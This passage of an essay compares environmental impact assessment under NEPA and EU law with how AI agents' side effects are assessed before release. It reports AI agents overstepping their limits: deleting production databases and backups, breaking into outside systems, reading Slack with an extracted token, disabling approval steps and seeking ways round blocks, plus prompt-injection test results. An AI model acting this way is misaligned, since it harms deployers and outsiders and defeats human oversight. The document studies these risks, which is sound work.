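# Environmental impact assessment as a model for assessing the side effects of AI agents

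## How environmental impact assessment works

Environmental impact assessment is the study of a project's likely effects on the environment before the decision whether to approve it. Governments use it for projects such as roads, dams, mines and power lines. Specialists survey the place, predict what the project would do to it and compare other ways of meeting the same need. They publish the result while there is still time to change the plan or drop it. The procedure could also be a model for assessing AI agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. An agent can have side effects, meaning changes that are not part of its task, and before releasing it the developer has to decide what to look for.

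Environmental impact assessment began in the United States as a way to make government agencies consider how their work affected the environment. A highway department, for example, had a mandate to build highways, but for most purposes it was not responsible for what they did to rivers or forests. *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, summarises the reformers' argument in the 1960s that without a national policy telling them to, agencies were "neither able nor inclined" to weigh their effects on the environment. An agency might lack the biologists and data to assess these effects, or it might have both and still choose not to do so.

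Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. It requires every federal agency to prepare a "detailed statement" before taking a major action that would significantly affect the human environment. The requirement applies only to federal agencies, but it affects many private and local projects because issuing a permit or funding infrastructure commonly counts as a federal action, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

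### A road through a wetland

In an invented example, a county wants to build a six-kilometre, two-lane road from a town to the nearest hospital, and the most direct route crosses a wetland. The county is the proponent, meaning the company or public body that wants to carry out the project. It needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency, to fill four hectares of the wetland with earth and stone, so NEPA applies.

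The first step is screening, or deciding whether a project needs an assessment and how thorough it should be. Staff at the Corps check whether a law exempts the road and whether it belongs to a class of actions that normally do little harm. If neither is true, they ask whether they can foresee a significant effect, meaning one important enough to require full study or to weigh in the decision. Resurfacing the old road would probably pass with little paperwork, but building four hectares of embankment in a wetland might well not.

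The next step is scoping, in which the agency decides which effects, places, periods and alternatives the assessment will study. A question left out at this stage is unlikely to be taken up later. An agency that plans a full statement must publish a notice of intent and invite the public to comment on impacts and alternatives. For the road, residents write in about frogs, road salt and flooded cellars. It is difficult to decide which indirect and cumulative effects to include. An indirect effect happens through a further step. For example, the road may make the fields beside it worth building on, and landowners and builders may then choose to put houses there. A cumulative effect is the combined effect of a project and other past, present and expected activities, such as the effect on the wetland of both the road and the drains already used by farms upstream. According to the Congressional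 Research Service, the Supreme Court in 2025 limited judges to asking whether an agency reasonably analysed the effects of the "project at hand", so agencies now largely decide which of these effects to study.

Assessors then need a baseline, the conditions against which they measure an effect. Ecologists count breeding frogs and hydrologists log the water level, preferably for more than one year, because a single dry spring would mislead them. But under amendments made in 2023, an agency need not undertake new scientific research unless a reasoned analysis depends on it (Minott, Fishman and Jacobs, 2023, *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?*). Much of a baseline may therefore come from old records.

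Predictions are made in a chain, each using the result of the one before. An embankment across a wetland acts as a low dam, and the hydrologist's model predicts that the August water level on the downstream side will be twelve centimetres lower than before. The ecologist estimates from that figure that in two years out of five the pools there will dry out before the tadpoles mature, which would cut the frog population by about a third. Any error in the water model carries over into the frog estimate. NEPA requires only the assessment of effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", a limit Congress added to the statute in 2023.

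Whether the loss of a third of the frogs is significant depends on how rare the species is, whether it breeds elsewhere in the district and how long the decline would last. The hydrologist's model is not enough to decide this, and two competent ecologists could disagree about it.

The assessors must also study a reasonable range of alternatives. The statute requires these to be technically and economically feasible and to suit the purpose of the proposal, and it requires an analysis of any environmental harm from doing nothing. For the county, the alternatives could be a longer route to the north, a viaduct on piles, improvements to the old road, or no road. The way the county words its purpose strongly affects which alternatives are suitable. The northern route looks weak from the start if the purpose is "a direct road to the hospital", whereas "faster ambulance journeys" would make a second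 ambulance station an option, which needs no fill in the wetland.

A mitigation measure is meant to avoid, reduce or make up for an effect. The viaduct would avoid most of the damage, culverts under the embankment would reduce it, and new ponds dug elsewhere would be intended to make up for it. Each measure requires a new prediction about whether it will work, because culverts silt up and frogs do not always move into new ponds.

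All of this goes into the impact statement, the published document that reports a full assessment. The statute requires it to cover effects, alternatives, unavoidable harm, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The county may draft the statement, but the lead federal agency remains responsible for its contents. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, cite an average length of 700 pages for American statements and a typical length of almost 10,000 pages for British offshore wind farms in 2013. They doubt that anyone reads documents this long in full.

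Agencies have usually published a draft statement for comment. The lead agency must consult any federal agency that has legal authority over the impacts or special expertise in them. For effects on frogs, that might be the Fish and Wildlife Service. The lead agency generally answers substantive comments before it issues the final statement, but it has no duty to change the statement in response, according to the Congressional Research Service. It then makes its decision, which it typically explains in a "record of decision".

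The last step in the textbook sequence is monitoring. After the road opens, somebody returns to count the frogs again and inspect the culverts. NEPA does not list monitoring among the things an impact statement must contain. Whether it happens depends largely on the conditions an agency attaches to its approval and on whether anyone enforces them.

### The three American levels of review

Few projects go through all of those steps. American agencies sort their actions into three levels of review. US law calls the middle level an "environmental assessment", which can be confused with environmental impact assessment, the name for the whole practice.

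A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that an agency has found normally has no significant effect. Before applying one, staff have typically checked for extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare plant on the site, that could make the effect significant. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for actions that have no foreseeable significant effect or whose effects are of unknown significance. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which means no full impact statement is needed, or in a decision to prepare one.

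GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report from the audit office of Congress, found that governmentwide counts of how many actions end up at each level were not readily available. The shares in the table come from a Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) estimate that GAO also reported in 2014. CEQ is the White House body that oversees NEPA. The time and page limits date from the 2023 amendments.

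| Level | When an agency uses it | Limits | Share of reviews (estimate reported in 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The type of action normally has no significant effect | None in the 2023 amendments | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | No significant effect is foreseeable, or its significance is unknown | One year, 75 pages | Under 5% |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | Two years, 150 pages (300 if extraordinarily complex) | Under 1% |

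More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). If the older estimate of shares still holds, about 95,000 of every 100,000 actions would receive categorical exclusions, and fewer than 1,000 would require full environmental impact statements.

Newer figures cover only energy projects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed a public collection of review documents, most of them from about 2000 to 2025, and found that 91% of 31,508 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management. The collection has gaps, including at the Army Corps of Engineers, which would handle the county's wetland permit. Zapatka and Landau warn against relying too much on counts,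 since a few very large projects can affect the environment more than thousands of small ones. They add that a high rate of exclusions is good only if agencies exclude the right actions.

At these rates, screening is the only step that most actions go through. It is also among the least public steps, because agencies typically take comments when they create a category of excluded actions, not when they apply it to a particular project.

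Agencies can also save work by assessing a plan or a class of projects once, in a programme-level assessment that later project assessments build on. If the state planned a dozen wetland roads, a single study could cover what they had in common, and each road would then need only a study of its own site. Minott and colleagues explain that under the 2023 amendments an agency may rely on such a study for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information appear, and after that only if it re-evaluates the analysis. Agencies seldom do this. Zapatka and Landau counted 161 programme-level or follow-on reviews among 1,326 assessments and statements for low-carbon energy and related technologies, about 12%. The follow-on statements took less time than standard ones, but the comparison leaves out the time agencies spent on the programme-level study.

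### Duties to study and powers to forbid

NEPA does not stop the road even if the final statement confirms that the wetland will lose its frogs. An agency must take what *The Legal Framework of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) calls a "hard look" at the consequences, but it need not rank them above its other concerns. In the leading case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The case concerned a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The Court wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it would mean losing the entire local herd of mule deer, provided that it had followed the procedure first.

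An agency can refuse a project only under a law other than NEPA. Finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, and separate statutes generally govern the permit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026). In the county's case that statute is the Clean Water Act, under which the Corps can reject the application. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text behind the law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, likewise describes NEPA as a procedure that mandates no "particular outcome".

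It is disputed whether a duty that forbids nothing can change decisions. Biber (2026), in *NEPA is an environmental protection law*, argues that lawyers and politicians have long known that procedure shapes outcomes. In the road example, a county that knows it must publish the frog figures beside the price of a viaduct may choose the viaduct before the draft comes out. Bond and colleagues argue that decision-makers who already hold a strong view pick out the evidence that suits them, and that defenders of the practice have never shown that it is worth its cost. Their paper is a self-described "thought piece" without a structured method, so it does not settle the matter, but the inability to demonstrate value after fifty years weakens the defenders' case. Part of the difficulty is that the best results are hard to observe, since a harmful plan that a proponent quietly redraws never appears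 in any statement.

European law has both kinds of rule. The European Community adopted its directive on environmental impact assessment in 1985, and the EU has since revised it. The directive lists projects that always need an assessment, such as motorways, and others, such as short two-lane roads, that member states screen to decide whether they need one. The authority must take the findings into account when it decides whether to approve a project, but the directive does not require a particular decision. In that respect it resembles NEPA.

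Article 6(3) of the 1992 Habitats Directive sets a different sort of rule, which protects a network of designated nature sites. If a plan or project is likely to have a significant effect on such a site, the authority must assess the implications for the site's conservation objectives, and it may consent only once it is certain that the project will not harm the site's integrity. If the county's wetland were a protected European site, the burden of proof would be reversed, and serious unresolved doubt about the frogs would be enough to block the road. Article 6(4) makes an exception for projects that have no alternative and serve an overriding public interest, but a state that uses it must compensate for the damage.

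Procedural regimes have spread most widely. Most countries now require environmental impact assessment in some form, and Bond and colleagues call it "globally mandated". But the requirement is not secure everywhere, since a British act of 2023 gave ministers the power to replace the assessment regulations in England with a different system of reporting.

### The American rulebook

NEPA itself is short, and for nearly five decades agencies took their detailed instructions from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). The CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces these rules back to guidelines from 1970. In 1977 President Carter ordered the CEQ to write regulations and told agencies to follow them, and the CEQ issued them in 1978. They changed little until 2020, when the first Trump administration cut them back. The Biden administration largely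 restored them in two stages, the first in 2022, which dealt with indirect effects and cumulative impacts (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*), and the second in May 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. The CEQ concluded that without the order it probably had no authority to bind other agencies, and it rescinded all the regulations, effective April 2025. It confirmed the rescission in January 2026, after receiving about 108,000 public submissions, and made no changes to the rule. Agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which are non-binding guidance that a new administration can more easily change, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The December 2026 law requires agencies to revise these procedures by 1 June 2027, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits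 to 150 Days* (2026).

The basic duty to study and publish survived all of this, but the answers to three practical questions kept changing. Anyone who tried to write a similar duty for AI agents would face the same questions. The first is which effects to include, since an assessor could list hundreds and a reader can absorb perhaps a dozen. The second is how far to follow the chain of effects. The assessment of a road could stop at the embankment's effect on frogs, or it could also cover the houses that other people build beside the road. The third is how to keep an assessment honest when its author works for the party that wants the project approved.

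## How AI agents are assessed before release

An AI agent can send a supplier an order for screws, read the reply and pay the invoice without a person starting each step, whereas a chatbot can draft the order but somebody has to send it.

In an invented example, an organisation that builds AI models (a developer) turns its newest model into a procurement agent. The first organisation to use the agent (its first deployer) is a furniture maker with 200 employees. The firm connects the agent to its email, a purchasing account, and the code that links its stock records to its suppliers. When screws or varnish run low, the agent emails suppliers for prices, compares the answers and places an order. A year later the developer sells the same agent to 5,000 firms.

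### What counts as a side effect

A side effect has to fall outside the agent's task, so not every mistake is one. Suppose the furniture maker asks for 10,000 screws. If the agent buys the wrong length, it has done its task badly. If it buys the right screws but deletes a folder of old quotations to make room in the mailbox, the deletion is a side effect. So is a change to the stock code that switches off an approval step, even if nobody notices for months. The definition also excludes misuse, because the harm is then the task the person asked for.

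*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its usual name, "negative side effects". It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker, because an objective that covers one feature of a large environment in effect gives no value to the rest. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting.

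"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argues that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disturbance is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it. The paper compares side effects to negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, and adds that a side effect everybody likes needs no prevention. The objectives of American highway departments in the 1960s similarly left out harm to their surroundings.

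Unlike the robot in the example, which learns from a numerical reward, the furniture maker's agent gets its instructions in ordinary English. Current models have also learned a lot of common sense that no instruction spells out, and their developers train them to be careful with consequential actions. Even so, an instruction to buy screws leaves almost everything else in the firm unmentioned.

Agents have since caused damage of this kind in real companies. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change the working system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

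A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for managing rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes an account from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent found mismatched login credentials in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. It then used an access token with broad permissions to send the company's cloud provider a single command that deleted the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage that also affected the company's customers.

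Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* later reported that the company's models had entered three organisations' systems without permission.

The accounts of the two deletions come mainly from the customers who lost the data, so the details may be one-sided. But the PocketOS case shows that the damage an agent can do depends heavily on where it is deployed. If the token had carried narrower permissions, the same model could not have deleted the backups. The model's developer could not have inspected that token before release. Unlike an ecologist, who can visit a wetland before the county builds its road, a developer tests a model without knowing which companies will use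 it or what access they will give it.

### Algorithmic impact assessments

Lawyers and researchers had already borrowed from environmental law to assess earlier software that scores people or helps officials make decisions about them. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed requiring police departments to publish an "algorithmic impact statement", modeled on NEPA's impact statement, before adopting software that predicts crime. The statement would compare the available options and their discriminatory effects, and the public could comment on it.

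Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, extended the idea to public agencies in general in their 2018 framework, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. An agency would assess its own systems and tell the public about a new one before acquiring it. Outside researchers would have access to study the system over time, and people affected by its decisions could challenge them. Selbst and the AI Now group both kept NEPA's provision for outsiders to take part while the agency can still change its plans.

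Canada's federal government then made a version compulsory for its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It would cover a system that ranks benefit applications but not the furniture maker's agent. The official in charge must complete and publish the impact assessment before the system goes into production.

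The Canadian assessment is a scored questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a system receives places it at one of four impact levels: little or none (up to 25%), moderate (26% to 50%), high (51% to 75%) or very high (76% and above). If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may take 15% off the system's risk score.

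A system with 95 risk points, for example, scores 56% and is rated Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, the deduction lowers the risk score to about 81 points, or 48%, and the system is rated Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III. The level determines which safeguards the directive requires, including the extent of human involvement in decisions. Government of Canada guidance also requires peer review at Levels II, III and IV.

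The questionnaire has practical strengths. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before production, when they check the answers against the system they built. They must update it if the system's functions or scope change. The scoring is public, so an outsider can see why a system received its level.

Its weaknesses come from the same scoring. Questions about consultation carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 87% and claim the deduction. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer. Under the Habitats Directive, by contrast, doubt about a project's effects counts against approving it.

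In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues distinguished harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which are the measures institutions use to stand in for harms. They argued that these measures become meaningful when one party has to answer to another that can judge it and demand changes. Environmental assessment developed such relationships over decades, through agencies, courts and organised residents. Without them, experts tend to measure what is convenient, and people harmed by a system may not find their complaints reflected in the assessment. The Canadian scoring gives some support to this concern, since questions about data can add 55 points and questions about effects on rights, health and livelihoods only 52.

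Selbst also became more cautious once the proposals extended to private companies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from 2021, he distinguished two purposes. An assessment could make a company think about harm early enough to change its design, and could leave a record from which regulators and the public learn. He expected the first purpose to be undermined inside companies, where lawyers try to limit liability and managers turn open questions into routine procedures. The second could be achieved even with half-hearted compliance, because an imperfect record would still give lawmakers information they lack.

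### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

For the most capable AI models, the nearest thing to an impact statement is the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because OpenAI tested the model in tools much like those of the furniture maker. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. The reported tests cover areas including harmful requests, medical answers, factual errors, computer hacking and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails.

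The tests most relevant to side effects took place in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The testers wrote ambiguous instructions, supplied resources that looked alike and set up complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each task. They counted unintended outcomes. They ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions about when the agent must ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

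| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

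Astra did much better than Sol. The confirmation policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third but made almost no difference to its data leaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials alongside these rates, so the difference between 4.3% and 4.5% may be due to chance.

The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the furniture maker cannot conclude that 4.3% of its orders will go wrong. The rate in ordinary purchasing could be far lower, and the company cannot work it out from the table. The county's ecologist, by comparison, estimates how many frogs a particular wetland will lose, and somebody can later check the estimate by counting the frogs.

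OpenAI came closer to a forecast by simulating its own employees' coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Flags at levels 1 and 2 appeared on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

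Several of the level 3 cases fit the definition of a side effect well. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages on Slack without the user's explicit permission. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run hourly and fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every available action across the helper's connections to chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The helper might do exactly what the user wanted and still leave the company more exposed. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is better evidence about its internal use of the model than about customers' use.

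In other tests, a warning or an access restriction blocked the task, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. When a second AI model had refused permission for a specific command, Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while Sol did in 5% of trials.

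OpenAI ran most of these tests itself but also reports results from outsiders. Gray Swan, a security testing company, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that an attacker allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. These figures are among the more relevant in the card for an agent that reads suppliers' emails.

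The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 trials the model went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to plant malicious code in outside software projects. After the testers stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 trials. A deployer can give such an instruction only if it has thought of the danger beforehand. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had three days for its tests. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

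OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but gave it no single overall risk rating. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy allowed the release with stronger safeguards, including automated monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Similarly, a significant effect under NEPA does not by itself stop a project. Unlike an impact statement, which has to estimate what a project will probably do, the "Critical" rating describes what Astra is capable of doing.

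Anthropic publishes an overall judgement on one question, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised that risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Both cards refer to Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which sets out the argument for the rating in a series of numbered claims. A new model's card can therefore discuss mainly what has changed, much as an environmental assessment of a single project builds on one for the wider programme.

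Ratings like these depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic released the next versions on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still "low". He disputed Anthropic's decision on whether the model had crossed a threshold for autonomy. He also described the company's assessments in general as "a function of vibes", although he thought they usually led to good decisions. He wanted Anthropic to state what test result would have crossed its biology threshold. Environmental assessors who call the loss of a third of the frogs insignificant are likewise asked what loss would be significant.

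The furniture maker can learn very little about an agent's side effects from a "low" rating for catastrophic risk, because the agent could empty the firm's mailbox every week without affecting that rating.

### What the law requires

The legal duties on developers also mainly concern catastrophes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a comparable scale. Before putting a model on the market, they must send a report to the EU's AI Office, and they must generally involve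 independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary of the report.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. As signed in September 2025, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of those risks and states how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deletion at PocketOS falls far below this threshold. Anthropic uses one compliance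 framework for both the California act and the EU code, and engages outside evaluators under it.

Article 27 of the AI Act places a third duty on some deployers, who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Among the AI assessments described here, only this one and Canada's cover a particular use in a particular organisation.

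The duty in Article 27 has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 27 is in section 3.

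The amending law kept the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them, according to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The law also lets deployers refer to the data protection impact assessments that they may already have to write under EU privacy law. EDRi worries that deployers will use this as a shortcut and look only at risks to personal data. Such an assessment could miss, for example, a system that handles data properly but refuses loans unfairly.

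If the furniture maker were in the EU, it would not have to do an assessment under Article 27, because it is a private company that provides no public service and Annex III does not list purchasing as a high-risk use. Its agent's access to employees' email might require a data protection assessment, but that assessment would not cover the stock code or most of the purchasing account.

### Steps with and without a counterpart

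The table sets the steps of an environmental assessment beside the nearest AI practice.

| Environmental step | Nearest counterpart for AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Canada's four levels; size thresholds in SB 53; capability thresholds in developers' policies | Partial |
| Scoping | The developer's choice of tests; the four risks in the EU code | Partial |
| Baseline | An older model's results on the same tests | Partial |
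| Prediction | Test results and simulated deployments | Partial |
| Judging significance | OpenAI's "Critical" level; Anthropic's "low" rating | Mainly for catastrophic risks |
| Alternatives | Canada's questions about the reasons for automation | Almost none |
| Mitigation | Confirmation policies, monitoring and restricted access | Close |
| Published statement | System cards; Canada's published results | Close |
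| Public comment on a draft | No counterpart in system cards, SB 53 or the EU code | None |
| Approval by a separate authority | No counterpart in SB 53 or the EU code | None |
| Monitoring | Developers' monitoring; incident reports to authorities | Partial |
| Programme-level assessment | Anthropic's company-wide risk report | Partial |

The lack of a draft stage limits what outsiders can achieve. People can comment on the county's draft statement while the wetland is still there. OpenAI has revised the Astra card several times, but only since publication. It corrected a set of health results, explained the limits of its alignment tests more fully, and added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. These changes are useful to readers, but customers were already using the model when OpenAI made them.

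System cards also contain no real study of alternatives. They compare a new model with older ones, which helps a customer decide whether to upgrade. The furniture maker has other choices. It could let the agent draft orders for an employee to send, or give it access to the purchasing account but not the code. It could also use no agent and set its existing stock software to reorder screws whenever the count falls below 2,000. Each choice would expose the firm to different side effects, which the developer's tests of the model do not compare.

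The largest gap is the lack of a site study. The developer's system card resembles a programme-level study of a dozen wetland roads, with no separate study of each site to follow it. None of the three sets of rules on developers and deployers requires the furniture maker to check whether its agent's access token can delete backups, or which confidential letters are in the mailbox the agent reads. When the developer sells the agent to 5,000 firms, they all receive the same card, although each will connect the agent to different accounts with different permissions.

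## What an effect is measured against

A furniture maker that did study its own accounts and permissions would still have to decide what to compare the agent with. This point of comparison is called the baseline, and changing it can shrink an effect or turn a loss into a gain. If the agent emails confidential prices to the wrong supplier four times a year, that is worse than never making the mistake but better than an employee who used to make it nine times a year.

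### Three baselines for one wetland

Assessors can compare a project's expected results with today's conditions, with the conditions they expect without the project, or with conditions before people damaged the site. Suppose the county's wetland has 900 breeding frogs today. A survey in the 1950s, before the farms upstream dug their drains, found 3,000. The drains are still drying the wetland, so ecologists expect only 620 frogs in ten years even without the road. With the road they expect 600, because the embankment would mostly dry out pools that the drains will dry out anyway.

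| Baseline | Frogs in the baseline | Frogs in ten years with the road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's conditions | 900 | 600 | 33% fewer |
| Ten years ahead without the road | 620 | 600 | 3% fewer |
| The 1950s | 3,000 | 600 | 80% fewer |

The future without the road is the best guide to what the county's decision would change, but it has to be forecast. If the farms were about to close their drains, the frogs might recover to 1,500 without the road and only 1,000 with it. An assessor who used today's count of 900 would conclude that the road added 100 frogs, when it would leave the wetland with 500 fewer than it would have had without the road. A comparison with the 1950s survey would not separate the harm done by the road from the harm done by the drains, but it does show that the population has already fallen by 70% and may not survive another loss.

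The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires the developer of a project to describe the current state of the environment and outline how it would probably change without the project, as far as "reasonable effort" allows. The clause does not mention a third possible baseline, the environment as it was before any damage.

If assessors don't compare against a past state, each assessment treats the damage left by earlier projects as normal, a problem known as the shifting baseline. Suppose a wetland has 3,000 frogs, and five projects in turn each remove a tenth of those remaining. The fifth assessor finds about 1,970 frogs and predicts a loss of about 200. Each assessor predicts a 10% loss, but together the projects remove 41% of the original frogs. This is one reason assessors also have to study how damage adds up across projects.

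Even "today's conditions" can be ambiguous. *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (Werdegar, 2010) concerned a ConocoPhillips refinery whose permits allowed more pollution than it produced. The local air district had used the permitted maximum as its baseline. If permits allowed 100 tonnes a year, actual emissions were 60 and a project would raise them to 90, the project would look like a cut of 10 tonnes when measured against the permits, even though emissions would rise by 30. The California Supreme Court ruled that the district should have used the physical conditions that existed. By the same reasoning, if the furniture maker's staff have always been able to delete old invoices but never do, an agent that deletes them has changed something.

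The ruling still left assessors some choice of baseline. In a 2020 case about another refinery project, the same district used near-peak emissions (the 98th percentile) as its baseline, while opponents wanted the average. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court of appeal accepted the district's choice because judges must uphold a baseline that substantial evidence supports.

### The no-action alternative

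In American law, the alternatives an agency studies always include the future without the project. Under this "no action" alternative, the agency refuses the permit or drops the plan. NEPA requires the statement to analyse the environmental harm from doing nothing, which for the county could include the extra fuel that ambulances burn on the longer route.

The law of December 2026 may not have changed this requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists only data standards and changes to terminology and cross-references for the part of NEPA that contains the requirement. But that summary describes the version senators introduced in September, and Congress passed a later one.

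Conditions usually change even if a project does not go ahead. Farm drains keep working, for example, and an old road still needs repairs. Somebody has to forecast these changes, and a gloomy forecast makes almost any project look harmless. The boldest forecast of this kind is that somebody else will do the damage if the proponent does not.

### Coal that others would have mined

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for mining, relied on that forecast when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal, 230 million tons a year. Power stations burning that coal would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of total US emissions in 2008. The BLM nevertheless concluded that the leases would make no appreciable difference to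 national emissions. Its argument, usually called perfect substitution, ran as follows:

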